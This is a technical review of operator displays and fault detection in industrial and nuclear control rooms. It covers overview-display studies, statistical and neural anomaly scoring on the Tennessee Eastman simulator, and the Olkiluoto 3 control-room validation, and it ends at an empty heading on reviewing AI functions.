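Study 2 used an overview that the designers had made for another plant. It divided the plant's systems among eight smaller pictures and used the other plant's red and green colour code, which conflicted with the workstation screens. This could plausibly cause errors, because if green means "running" on the workstation and "stopped" on the overview, an operator has to remember which display a colour came from.

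The thirteen operators answered 86 percent of the questions correctly and took about 15 seconds per question. Accuracy was lowest when they had both displays. Fernandes and colleagues concluded from this and the slower answers that an overview that does not match the workstations may reduce performance.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant, and operators answered fastest when they had both displays. The difference in accuracy between the two studies was not significant either.

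Another likely explanation for the slower answers is that some of the operators in Study 2 came from boiling-water plants and did not know the simulated process as well, whereas everyone in Study 1 came from a pressurised-water plant. The boiling-water operators took twice as long per question as their colleagues, a difference of about 10 seconds. The pressurised-water operators in Study 2 therefore took about 10 seconds, close to the 9 seconds in Study 1, so most of the 6-second gap between the studies probably came from the operators' backgrounds.

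The researchers acknowledge that the overviews also differed in layout and level of detail, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of matching colours and symbols.

Matching the overview to the workstation screens is still sensible. Braseth and Fernandes interviewed eight crews, 28 operators in all, and several said the two should look alike. Some had trouble because the overview drew trends differently from how they pictured them. The American guideline NUREG-0700 and the international standard ISO 11064 also call for consistency.

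The crews liked the overview as a fixed reference that they could read without opening any pages, and they wanted to keep detailed work on the workstations. They said it helped the whole crew, including the supervisor at the back of the room, share an understanding of the plant's state. They complained that the text was too small and that the alarm symbols did not stand out enough. Only one crew had used an overview before, so these were mostly first impressions.

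Consistency will be hard to achieve in older American plants. Kovesdi, Mohon and colleagues (2020) note in *Development of an Advanced Integrated Operations Concept for Hybrid Control Rooms* that plants usually replace one worn-out system at a time and can end up with screens with different designs. An overview for such a control room would have to match several styles.

### Turbine start-ups and emergencies in Idaho

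In August 2017, Idaho National Laboratory tested an overview that covered only the turbine. One crew of three licensed operators started up the turbine three times on a simulator of their own plant. They used the existing analog controls, then a digital system with two screens, and finally the same digital system with the overview above it.

| Interface | Time to start the turbine |
|---|---|
| Analog controls | 42 min 49 s |
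| Digital screens | 38 min 24 s |
| Digital screens and overview | 34 min 44 s |

The crew always used the interfaces in this order. The researchers doubted that practice explained the improvement, because the operators already knew the start-up procedure well. But the operators had no training on the digital screens. The start-up with the overview was their second on those screens, so they would probably have been faster even without the overview.

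Eye-tracking glasses showed that, with the overview, the turbine operator spent less time looking at the alarms and digital control screens and more time looking at the steam instruments elsewhere on the panels. The researchers suggested that the overview drew the operator's attention to a reading, which the operator then checked on the panels. This could reflect broader awareness, or it could reflect distrust, since one indicator on the overview was faulty and the plant's rules required operators to confirm some digital readings on the analog instruments.

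The operators rated their own workload and situation awareness after the runs. Neither rating differed significantly between the digital system with the overview and the same system without it. Workload seemed somewhat higher with the analog controls, but with three people the result was only marginal (p = 0.067). The operators still preferred the analog controls overall. They liked being able to read the overview from across the room, but said they would have chosen different vibration readings for it.

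Idaho researchers had also studied overviews whose contents change with the task. *Full Scale Evaluation of How Task-Based Overview Displays Impact Operator Workload* (Spielman, Hill and colleagues, 2016) describes displays that switch to the readings needed for emergency procedures when the reactor shuts down. They were meant to spare operators from walking back and forth along the panels. Switching makes the overview more relevant, but operators can no longer rely on it always showing the same readings.

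Seven laboratory employees took part. All had been nuclear operators in the Navy, but none still worked in operations. They trained for two days and then dealt with coolant leaks and steam generator faults, with and without the displays. Unlike the turbine study, this one varied the order between crews. But the main measures were again the participants' own ratings, and with seven people the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.

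Also in July 2016, Le Blanc, Bower and colleagues wrote in *Baseline Study Methodology for Future Phases of Research* that numerous studies had produced little or no evidence that overviews had statistically significant effects on operators' performance. They blamed the small number of available crews and the many factors besides the display that affect how a crew handles an accident. They planned to combine full simulator scenarios with short question-and-answer tasks, which are less realistic but easier to control.

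### Why the results differ

The ethylene operators had to find the right pages while an upset developed. In the 2024 Halden studies, the researchers opened all the necessary pages beforehand and told the operators not to touch them. This made the comparison fairer in one respect, but it removed the keyhole effect from the experiment. If an overview helps mainly by saving operators from searching through pages, these studies could not have shown that benefit.

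The baseline differed too. The ethylene study compared the ASM screens with the traditional screens of an older plant, each of which showed one page at a time. At Halden, the researchers added an overview to workstation screens that already followed Information Rich Design, with trends and muted colours, so there was less left to improve.

The ethylene operators had also used their screens for years, whereas most operators in the nuclear studies were new to the overview. Some crews interviewed at Halden said they needed time and training to use it well. A first trial may therefore underestimate the overview's benefit. But the ethylene study used two different plants, so it may well have overestimated the benefit.

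Crew size matters because a wall display is largely meant to be shared. An operator answering questions alone on a tablet gains nothing from a supervisor being able to see the same display. The most favourable nuclear result came from crews of two handling realistic scenarios, but the follow-up in the same control room did not reproduce it, so teamwork can't be the whole explanation.

A better experiment would have the same crews handle upsets that require them to search for information, with no overview, with a matching overview, and with one that differs only in its colours and symbols. It would need more crews than most of these studies had, and enough training beforehand that the overview was no longer new to them.

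## Statistical summaries of a chemical plant: the Tennessee Eastman process

An overview display still shows dozens of readings, and the operator has to notice when one looks wrong. A statistical summary reduces the plant's readings to one or two numbers that measure how unusual they are. The operator investigates when a number crosses its limit.

Researchers have mostly tested these summaries on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. The best methods detect most of its standard faults, but similar methods have scored much lower on real equipment. The tests also measured how well the summaries separated faulty from normal running, not whether they helped an operator.

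### The simulated plant

*A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) describes a computer model of a plant that turns gases into two liquid products, G and H. The reactions give off heat, so the reactor needs cooling water. A condenser and a separator then split the liquid from the leftover gas. A compressor sends the gas back to the reactor, and a column called a stripper purifies the product.

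The model has 41 measurements and 12 valves. Most studies use the measurements and 11 of the valve settings, for a total of 52 values. Temperatures, pressures, levels and flows arrive every three minutes. The 19 measurements of chemical composition come from analysers that take 6 to 15 minutes.

The simulator comes with about 20 standard faults. Some make a condition, such as the cooling water's temperature, jump to a new value. Others make a condition fluctuate randomly or a valve stick, and a few have no published cause. The usual test, as in *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021), trains a method on 500 normal samples and then tests it on a run of 960 samples, which covers 48 hours. The fault starts after eight hours, so 160 samples are normal and 800 are faulty.

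The simulator became popular partly because chemical companies keep their data confidential. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 12 percent of the methods had been applied to real industrial data.

### Principal components

Suppose a pump has a flow meter and a meter for the current its motor draws. When the flow rises, the current usually rises too. If an engineer plots a year of normal readings, with flow on one axis and current on the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud.

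Principal component analysis finds the longest axis of that cloud, which has 52 dimensions, one for each reading. This axis is the first principal component. The second is the longest axis at right angles to the first, and so on. The engineer keeps the first several components, which describe how the readings normally move together, and treats the rest as noise. In *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025), which used ten copies of the simulated plant running in parallel, the first 22 components accounted for about 80 percent of the variation.

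The readings have different units, so the computer first standardises each one by subtracting its normal average and dividing by its standard deviation (its typical distance from that average). A standardised flow of 2 is two standard deviations above average.

Two statistics then summarise each new set of readings. T² measures how far the plant has moved from its average along the components the engineer kept:

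**T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ**

Here t₁ is the plant's current position along the first component, λ₁ is the normal variance (the squared standard deviation) along it, and k is the number of components kept. Dividing by λ gives less weight to movement in directions where the plant often moves a long way.

Q, also called the squared prediction error, measures how far the readings depart from the usual patterns:

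**Q = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₘ − x̂ₘ)²**

Each x is one of the m standardised readings, and x̂ is the value that the kept components predict for it.

### Two readings that disagree

If the pump's flow and current are each scaled to unit variance and have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the long axis of the cloud of data points and 0.1 across it, so the engineer keeps only the long axis.

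If both readings are 2, the position along the axis is (2 + 2)/√2, or about 2.83, so T² is 2.83²/1.9, or about 4.2. The point lies exactly on the axis, so Q is 0. The pump is working unusually hard, but the two readings still have their usual relationship.

Now suppose the flow is 1.5 and the current is −1.5. The two cancel along the axis, so T² is 0. The component predicts 0 for both readings, so Q is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

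| Flow, current | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| −2, −2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 1.5, −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Average in normal running | 1 | 0.1 |
| Limit exceeded by 1% of normal readings | 6.6 | 0.66 |

The limits are calculated for readings that follow a bell curve. Each reading in the third row is ordinary, since a reading in normal operation is at least that far from average about 13 percent of the time. But the combination gives a Q almost seven times the limit. The superintendent at Three Mile Island saw a similar combination, a high water level with low pressure.

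Q is similar to the imbalance shown on an ecological display, but the computer finds how the readings relate from past data, so engineers don't have to work out which ones should agree.

Q can also reveal a frozen sensor, which can look healthy on an overview display. If the flow meter sticks at its average while the current keeps varying normally, Q exceeds its limit about a quarter of the time, so the alarm would be intermittent. Ordinary limits on the flow would never trigger an alarm.

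T² is less informative because squaring removes the sign. The first two rows of the table have the same T² value, 4.2, although one pump is running hard and the other is barely running. An operator who sees only that value can't tell whether to reduce or increase the flow.

### Tracing an alarm back to a sensor

A contribution plot is a bar chart showing how much each reading adds to the statistic. For Q, a reading's contribution is the squared difference between the reading and its predicted value. According to *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (2018), these plots are popular because they are easy to build and need no prior knowledge of the plant.

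Suppose the readings from three thermometers in one vessel normally rise and fall together, and the engineer keeps one component that weights them equally. The predicted value for each thermometer is then the average of the three readings.

| Standardised readings | Predicted value | Contributions to Q | Faulty thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 4, 1, 1 | First |
| 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 4 | First and second |

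In the first row, the faulty thermometer has the tallest bar, but the two healthy ones also have bars because the faulty reading has raised the values predicted for them. Engineers call this smearing. In the second row, the first two thermometers share a calibration error, but the only healthy one has the tallest bar, so a technician who trusted the plot would replace the wrong instrument.

Smearing also affects more refined plots. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) describes a simulation in which the seventh of 15 readings had a constant error. One method estimated how much of the alarm each reading could explain by itself. It correctly identified the seventh reading but also gave high values to four healthy ones.

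Automatic control can also make a working part look faulty. In the simulator's fault 4, the cooling water entering the reactor changes temperature. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) plots the contributions for this fault, and by far the tallest bar is for the setting of the cooling water valve. The paper counts this as a success, and the bar does direct attention to the right part of the plant. But the valve is working properly, and the controller has moved it to compensate for the water. The water's inlet temperature is not among the 41 measurements, so no bar could have shown the cause. The display should therefore mark which bars are valve settings, so that the operator asks why the controller moved the valve before sending someone to repair it.

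### How many faults the statistics catch

The detection rate is the share of faulty samples that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal samples that do. *Explainability* (2021) reports average detection rates of 62 percent using T² and 75 percent using Q for principal component analysis with 15 components.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared five methods on 17 of the faults:

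- Sensor limits raise an alarm when any reading is more than three standard deviations from its average.
- Principal component analysis, in a variant called multi-scale, uses the error in the predicted readings, as Q does.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and reconstructs them. Its anomaly score is the reconstruction error, so it works like Q but can also learn curved relations.
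- A regression ensemble predicts each reading from all the others with a separate linear formula.
- An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, learns how the readings normally change over time.

They report accuracy, the percentage of samples that a method classified correctly, whether normal or faulty:

| Fault | Sensor limits | Principal components | Autoencoder | Regression ensemble | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
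| 4: reactor cooling water | 87 | 85 | 86 | 100 | 99 |
| 5: condenser cooling water | 41 | 16 | 66 | 100 | 29 |
| 10: temperature of feed C | 49 | 19 | 19 | 66 | 21 |
| 19: unknown | 42 | 9 | 10 | 69 | 23 |
| Average of all 17 | 73 | 63 | 67 | 89 | 76 |

Plain sensor limits did better than principal components on all 17 faults, and better than the autoencoder on all but fault 5. The best method was a set of linear formulas. The paper's summary gives the ensemble's range as 80 to 100 percent, but the ensemble scored between 65 and 70 percent on five faults.

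The comparison is hard to interpret without false-alarm rates, which the paper omits. If 52 readings from normal operation varied independently, at least one would be beyond three standard deviations in about 13 percent of samples, or between two and three times an hour. Sensor limits may have caught more faults partly because they raised alarms more often. Some scores are also odd. On the usual test run, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 17 percent of the samples correctly, yet principal components scored 9 percent on fault 19. Either the test data or the scoring must have been different from usual.

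Ammar Khodja and colleagues also state that their alarm limit gave the most detections and the fewest false alarms. A single limit normally can't do this, because lowering a limit increases both detections and false alarms.

### The hardest faults

The comparison leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15. According to the ten-plant study of 2025, researchers regard faults 3 and 9 as "undetectable". Both disturb the temperature of one feed stream, but their effect on the other readings is too small to distinguish from normal variation. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) lists faults 9 to 11, 15 to 17 and 19 to 21 as challenging.

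Missing such a fault may be harmless. If the plant absorbs a slightly warmer feed and the product stays the same, the operator has nothing to do. In Fault 5, however, the controllers hide a lasting problem. The temperature of the condenser's cooling water changes, the controllers compensate, and most readings return to normal even though the water temperature does not. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) argues that a detector should still notify the operator in such a case. This is sensible, because a cooling valve that has gone from half open to nearly fully open can't open much further to counter the next disturbance.

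*Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2020) notes that adding up small deviations over many samples makes slowly developing faults detectable, but only a relatively long time after they begin.

### False alarms in a large plant

Engineers often set the limit so that 1 percent of normal samples exceed it. With a sample every three minutes, one statistic produces about five false alarms a day. An operator could handle five, since the usual guidelines allow 144 alarms a day.

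But the simulated plant has only 52 values. A refinery with 100,000 measurements would need about 1,900 summaries of that size, which at the same rate would produce over 9,000 false alarms a day, or more than six a minute. A delay like those on ordinary alarms would remove many of these false alarms. Larger summaries would also reduce the number, but one faulty reading is easier to miss among a thousand values than among fifty.

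### Learned scores on real equipment

Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, tested 27 methods based on neural networks. They used the F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms:

**F1 = 2 × correct alarms ÷ (2 × correct alarms + missed faults + false alarms)**

A perfect detector scores 1. The best network scored 0.97, but an untrained network scored 0.93 and came eleventh overall. Seven trained methods had the same score to four decimal places.

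High scores are easy to get on this test because most of the samples are faulty. The usual run has 800 faulty samples and 160 normal ones, so an alarm that was stuck on would miss no faults and score an F1 of 0.91. The identical scores of 0.93 suggest that several networks, at the limits chosen for them, did little better than a stuck alarm.

Chemical engineers in Germany have since collected data from real equipment. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, ran 119 experiments on a laboratory distillation plant, many with deliberate faults. Methods that had done excellently on the simulator gave "only very poor results" in preliminary tests on the plant's data. Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025), in *NoBOOM*, published a wider collection that includes data from a running process at the chemical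 company BASF.

The 2026 benchmark by Hartung and colleagues covers 30 methods, four of them classical. It uses data from a pilot plant in Straubing with 34 sensors and actuators, where faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operator mistakes. The average F1 fell from 0.86 on the simulator to 0.53 on the pilot plant, where the best score with any mixture was 0.72. Deep networks still did better than the classical methods, with a best average of 0.62 compared with 0.56.

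They attribute the fall to faults that develop gradually, controllers that mask them, and sensor noise 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulator. All three explanations are plausible, but they overstate the contrast with the simulator. Its faults are not all sudden jumps, and researchers normally run it with controllers because it is unstable without them.

A further cause is that the pilot plant's test data contain fewer faulty samples, which lowers F1 even for a detector that is no worse. The stuck alarm gives a rough baseline:

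| Test data | Faulty samples | F1 of a stuck alarm | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (usual run) | 83% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Ether mixture | 36% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The baseline uses the ordinary F1 score. Hartung and colleagues scored whole periods and penalised an alarm that spanned several faults, so a stuck alarm would probably score worse on their scale. But the averages are close enough to the baseline to suggest that much of the fall comes from the mix of samples. The simulator scores were therefore less impressive than they looked, but this doesn't make the pilot plant scores any better.

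Plants that make several products are also hard to monitor because their normal flows, pressures and temperatures depend on the product. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) ran the simulator in three modes, including one that made equal amounts of G and H and another that made nine times as much G as H. A single model trained on all three modes accepts any reading that is normal for at least one product, so it can miss a reading that is wrong for the current product. A model trained on only one product would raise an alarm whenever the plant switched to another.

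### What an operator can do with a score

An operator who sees an anomaly score of 8 against a limit of 5 knows to look at the plant, but not where to look or what to do. The score condenses 52 values into one, so states that require different actions can have the same score. A high flow with a low motor current might mean a faulty flow meter or a liquid that has become thinner. The operator should replace the meter in the first case and check the feed in the second.

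Some researchers go further and train a program to name the fault. Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested several classifiers, and the best was right almost 99 percent of the time. It was an LSTM that processes a stretch of data both forwards and backwards. It learned from labelled examples of 20 faults, and the researchers acknowledge that real pilot plants typically lack such labels. Like a program that labels alarm floods, it also needs a way to report that no known fault fits.

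The 99 percent figure needs checking. If faults 3, 9 and 15 were indistinguishable, a classifier that was perfect on the other 17 and guessed among those three would be right about 90 percent of the time. The program may have found patterns that the detectors missed, or parts of the same simulated run may have ended up in both the training and the test data, which would make the test too easy. The paper gives the proportions of the split but does not say whether each run was kept entirely in one set.

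A more modest display would show the score as a trend and, below it, the few readings that contribute most, each with its measured and predicted values. An operator who sees "flow 100, expected 90" can check the flow against a second meter. The calculation already produces the predicted values, so displaying them takes little extra work. A failed sensor can, through smearing, make the predictions for healthy readings wrong, so the display should also show the sensor checks.

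Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, most of them at the control system manufacturer ABB, describe a tool that computes anomaly scores with autoencoders and other networks and highlights the tags responsible. They tried it on data from Draugen, a Norwegian oil platform, but report no measurements of whether operators using it found faults sooner or chose better actions. Operators didn't use a score in the benchmarks on the simulator and the distillation plants either. Anomaly scores are meant to help before the first alarm, as the ecological displays at Halden did with unfamiliar faults. But a high detection rate doesn't establish that a crew would notice the score, believe it and find the cause in time.

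## Olkiluoto 3: testing a computerised control room before the reactor starts

Olkiluoto 3 is a nuclear reactor on the south-west coast of Finland, and its crews normally run it entirely from computer screens. In 2019, before the reactor had any fuel, six crews worked through long scenarios in a simulator while observers judged whether they could operate the plant safely. This test, called an integrated system validation, covered the screens, the procedures and the crew together, whereas a fault detector's score describes one piece of software working alone.

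Leitner and Miller (2022) describe the control room and the test in *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System*. They worked for the two outside firms that planned and ran the test. They published the method but not the crews' scores, so most of what is known about the control room's problems comes from a survey of its operators done after the reactor started.

### Eight screens, three walls and a backup panel

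Areva and Siemens built the reactor, a large pressurised-water type called the EPR, for the Finnish utility TVO. The normal crew is a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a shift supervisor. A safety engineer can join them if something goes seriously wrong. Each operator has eight screens and chooses what to show on them from a large set of ready-made pages. Three wall-sized displays show everyone the state of the plant.

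With eight screens instead of the two at Novovoronezh, an operator can keep a mimic of the feedwater system, its trends, the alarm list and several other pages open at once. This keeps more readings in view but doesn't condense them. The three wall displays provide the summary.

The screens and the wall displays are part of one computer system. If that system fails, the crew moves to a separate panel at the side of the room, which has conventional controls and partly analogue instruments.

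The backup panel is useful only if it keeps working when the screens fail. Suppose the screens and the panel are each out of action for one hour in a thousand. If their failures are unrelated, both will be out together for one hour in a million. But if one in ten screen failures also disables the panel, perhaps through a shared power supply, both will be out for one hour in ten thousand, a hundred times as long. The Finnish, French and British regulators made a similar point in 2009, when they jointly asked the EPR's designers to make its safety systems more independent of its ordinary control systems.

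The crew also has to recognise when to move to the panel. A frozen screen is harder to notice than a blank one because it can make the plant look steady. Once at the panel, the operators have to find their usual readings in unfamiliar places. *Human in the Loop* (Savioja, 2024), a talk by a section head at the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, lists difficulty switching between a control room's interface systems among the problems crews have had in newly built plants. Savioja does not name the plants, but Olkiluoto 3 was the only new Finnish reactor in operation.

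### From task analysis to validation

The NRC reviews new control rooms with the help of two documents. NUREG-0711 covers the design process, and NUREG-0700 is a collection of guidelines for the screens and controls themselves. Finland has its own regulations, but the team at Olkiluoto also drew on NUREG-0711. Boring, in *Formative Evaluation for Optimal Upgrades in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, sets out its twelve elements:

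| Phase | Elements |
|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Managing the programme; experience from other plants; dividing work between people and automation; task analysis; staffing and qualifications; important human actions |
| Design | Screens and controls; procedures; training |
| Verification and validation | Checks and tests of the finished design |
| Implementation and operation | Installing the design; monitoring how people perform with it |

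If a feedwater pump stops at full power, for example, either the operator or the control system could start the spare. In the planning phase, the designers look up how similar plants have coped and decide which should do it. If they choose the operator, the task analysis lists what the job requires: the flow to each steam generator, the water levels, the state of the spare pump, the control that starts it and the time available. If the water level will trigger a reactor shutdown in 90 seconds and an operator needs two minutes to start the spare, the designers should give the task to the control system.

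In the design phase, this list becomes a screen page, a written procedure and a training exercise, which all have to agree. An operator whose procedure calls for "pump B" will lose time if the screen shows pumps 1 and 2.

Verification checks the finished page against the list and guidelines such as those in NUREG-0700. Validation tests whether a crew can use that page and procedure to restore the feedwater in time while the telephone rings and other alarms come in. A page can pass verification because every reading is present and legible, yet fail validation because the operator was looking at a different page.

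Some of the guidelines in NUREG-0700 need only a ruler to check. It gives the minimum size of text as an angle at the reader's eye, about 16 minutes of arc, or roughly a quarter of a degree. Letters therefore have to be taller on a more distant display:

**minimum letter height = viewing distance × 0.0047**

That is about 3 mm on a desk screen 70 cm away and 23 mm on a wall five metres away. Other guidelines cover colour meanings, alarm layout, shared overview displays, computerised procedures and ways of marking data that may be invalid. Following them all makes a display readable and consistent but not necessarily informative, because an average of ten thermometer readings would hide a hot spot even in large, clear type.

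Boring's main objection to NUREG-0711 is that it mentions tests during design but requires them only at the end, when mistakes are hardest to fix. He proposes asking operators to comment on still pictures of the screens when the design is 30 percent complete, letting them use a working prototype at 70 percent, and holding a rehearsal at 100 percent if the earlier results leave any doubt.

### Twelve days in the simulator

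In February 2019, STUK concluded that the reactor met Finnish safety requirements, but TVO still needed separate permission to load fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator concludes Finnish EPR can operate safely*. The validation, which the team had been preparing since 2015, was part of the evidence for that permission.

Six licensed crews each worked through two of the four scenarios. One scenario covered normal operation, one covered an abnormal situation and two covered emergencies. Three crews worked through each scenario, which made twelve trials. The team ran one trial a day and planned for each to last three to six hours.

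The team added other complications, including smoke in the control room, faulty digital controls, the loss of the electronic operating manual, calls from the grid operator and a change of shift. The crews did not know which scenario they would get, and they promised in writing not to describe it to the other crews.

A human factors specialist and a simulator trainer watched each crew member. Three times in every trial, they stopped the simulator and sent the crew to another room to answer questions on tablets. They measured six things:

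| What they measured | How they judged it |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Three general criteria, three to five more for each scenario, and the crew's behaviour at four to eight critical points |
| Human error | Steps missed or done wrongly, and whether the crew noticed and corrected them |
| Situation awareness | Status reports, questions about the next task, and a choice of relevant readings |
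| Communication | Content and quality of messages at important moments |
| Coordination | Whether each operator knew what the others were doing |
| Workload | The operators' own ratings every 20 minutes |

The general criteria were that the crew should not let the situation escalate unexpectedly, damage major equipment or cause a significant delay. A criterion for one scenario might be that the reactor reached 25 percent power on time, or that the crew did not use the backup panel. The team set the criteria before the tests, which made it harder to excuse a poor result.

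The rule on errors left more room for judgement. A crew could not leave a severe error undetected and uncorrected, but the team decided case by case how many less severe errors were acceptable.

The standard for situation awareness was also lenient, because a crew passed if one member understood the situation and could act. A crew of three could therefore pass with two members mistaken, although crews do share their knowledge. In the test of relevant readings, operators saw six items, three of them correct. Someone who picked three at random would get at least two right half the time.

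### What the trials and the first year revealed

Leitner and Miller describe problems with the test. In one scenario, a telephone call was meant to persuade the crew to evacuate the control room and continue from a remote shutdown station. Some crews wanted to leave very quickly and others not at all, because they could not tell how dangerous the simulated situation was supposed to be. Leitner and Miller do not list any faults in the control room or any changes that followed from the trials.

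Situation awareness was the hardest thing to measure. When the observers asked operators about their next task, one might answer "power increase up to 5%" and another "open valve No. 1". Both answers were correct, but the observers could not tell whether the two operators had the same plan. Stopping the simulator slightly later could also have changed the correct answers.

TVO had to give further demonstrations on the training simulator in spring 2020 to gather more evidence that the control room supported safe operation, according to STUK's annual report (STUK, 2021). This suggests that the 2019 trials had left some question open, though STUK does not say which. The demonstrations ended in May, and STUK had no remarks on the results.

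*Initial Operating Experiences in a Digital Control Room* (Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues, 2024) reports the operators' later complaints. It covers a Finnish unit that went into operation in spring 2023, which can only be Olkiluoto 3. In December 2023, 26 of the 30 operators answered a 60-item questionnaire.

The operators were generally satisfied. They used the wall displays actively and did not consider the keyhole effect a major problem. Few reported misunderstandings from reading English on the screens while speaking Finnish to each other. But trainers told the researchers that issues had emerged that the validation tests had not addressed.

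The operators' clearest complaint was about procedures. They could choose between paper and electronic versions, and preferred paper because they had trained with it and found it easier to annotate and leaf through during long tasks. The electronic versions sometimes failed to open or scroll, and operators did not want to give up a screen of plant readings to display them.

By then, the plant had added screens to the workstations in response to operating experience. Some operators also wanted better alarm priorities and simpler access to data, and there were complaints about where the telephones stood and a camera system that did not work properly.

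The survey measured opinions, and satisfied operators can still make mistakes. A complaint after start-up doesn't necessarily mean that the validation failed, since validation concentrates on incidents and the survey covered everyday work. Still, trials lasting up to six hours should have been long enough for the crews to find a procedure that wouldn't scroll, unless they were already using paper.

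### When the screen and the procedure disagree

In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in 59 official event reports from several Chinese nuclear plants, covering 2021 to 2025. Two analysts independently marked whether each event involved a procedure problem, an interface problem, or both. A procedure problem could be a bad instruction or a failure to follow a good one.

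In one event, an operator took the symbol "O" on an isolation valve to mean closed, when it meant open. In another, a new operator pressed the wrong one of several similar buttons that were close together. In a third, the procedure gave an outdated name for a piece of equipment, and the operator then had to search among similar cabinets.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that interface problems amplify procedural ones and more than double the likelihood of a deviation. Their counts give less support for this than their abstract implies:

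| | Procedure problem | No procedure problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interface problem | 19 | 3 |
| No interface problem | 27 | 10 |

The odds of a procedure problem are 19 to 3 in the top row and 27 to 10 in the bottom row, so the odds ratio is 2.35. With so few events, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 10, which includes 1, or no effect (p = 0.24). Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that the result is not significant.

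A bigger difficulty is that the sample contains only events serious enough to report, not the many occasions when operators used the same screens and procedures successfully. It can show what went wrong in those events, but not how much a bad screen raises the chance of an error.

Direct disagreement between an interface and a procedure or drawing was also less common than the paper's title might suggest, playing a part in 5 of the 22 interface events. Poor layout played a part in 9, bad labels in 6 and ambiguous indications in 5, with some events counted more than once. Several of these problems concerned cabinets and equipment out in the plant, not control room screens.

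The paper's abstract reports interface problems in 42.6 percent of all events, but that figure covers only the less serious class of events. The share across all events is 22 of 59, or 37.3 percent. Xiao and colleagues also trained a program to predict which events involved a procedure problem. It was right 68 percent of the time, less than the 78 percent it would have achieved by answering "yes" for every event.

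Six graduate students then did 518 checking tasks on a simulator with deliberately confusing features, such as tags that differed only in their last letter. They made 22 errors, and in six of these they confused similar names or codes. The test had no set of clearly named tags for comparison, so it shows that such mistakes happen but not how many of them the names caused.

The individual events are more convincing than the statistics. An outdated name in a procedure is a specific fault that a plant can find and correct. Olkiluoto's operators mostly use paper procedures, so whenever engineers rename or move something on a screen, someone also has to update the printed copy.

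### What validation cannot show

Twelve trials are too few to rule out fairly frequent failures. If every trial succeeds, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results, at 95 percent confidence, is:

**1 − 0.05^(1/number of trials)**

| Successful trials | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 (one Olkiluoto scenario) | 63% |
| 12 (all of them) | 22% |
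| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Six crews would need about 50 days each to complete 299 trials. This calculation somewhat understates the value of the Olkiluoto test, because each trial contained several critical points, 48 to 96 across all the trials, and an expert can learn more from watching a crew than whether it passed. But the trials were not fully independent, since each crew took part twice. The test is better regarded as a search for serious design faults than as a measurement of how often crews will fail.

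Testing can also miss rare combinations of faults. A plant with only 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs of them, and Olkiluoto's team could test four scenarios. Boring notes that critics of integrated system validation have questioned how far one set of results applies to later situations. Designers can choose scenarios that strain different safety functions, but probably nobody would have chosen the sequence that occurred at Milford Haven.

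Someone also has to decide what a mixed result means. *Application of Systems Usability Case in an Integrated System Validation* describes an approach used for the modernised control room at Loviisa, Finland's other nuclear plant. The evaluators state what a good control room must achieve, then treat each problem found in the trials as evidence for or against the claim that this one achieves it. They still have to use judgement, but a regulator can see which problems they considered acceptable and why.

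A simulator also cannot reproduce faults that nobody knows about in the real equipment. Olkiluoto's uses an exact copy of the plant's control system software, Nuclear Engineering International reports, so the crews practised with the real screens and control logic. But in 2020, TVO found damaged insulation on wires in the control system's cabinets, which had already caused a few short circuits. Some of the plant's measuring instruments also proved less accurate than expected. Laarni and Koskinen, in *Method for Fidelity Evaluation of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators*, found little guidance on how to judge whether a training simulator is realistic enough.

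The software changed after the test as well. Creamer Media's *Olkiluoto 3 European pressurised reactor project, Finland* (2022) reports that in early 2022, about three years after the validation, TVO postponed connecting the reactor to the grid because its automation needed changes, especially on the turbine side. Fortum's *Apros success story OL3 commission support* (2025) describes a computer model that reproduced a growing oscillation in the plant. Engineers used the model to check new controller settings in cases such as the loss of a coolant pump or a sudden loss of electrical load.

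Fortum supplied the model, so its account is naturally favourable, but checking the settings this way was sensible. The check tested how the plant would respond but did not test whether operators would still understand that response. A crew that has learned to expect a slow swing in pressure after a pump stops may misread a faster one, even if every screen looks the same. The plant therefore has to decide after each change whether to repeat some of the crew trials. Monitoring performance in service, the last element of NUREG-0711, can catch some of the problems the plant misses.

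### Reviewing AI functions

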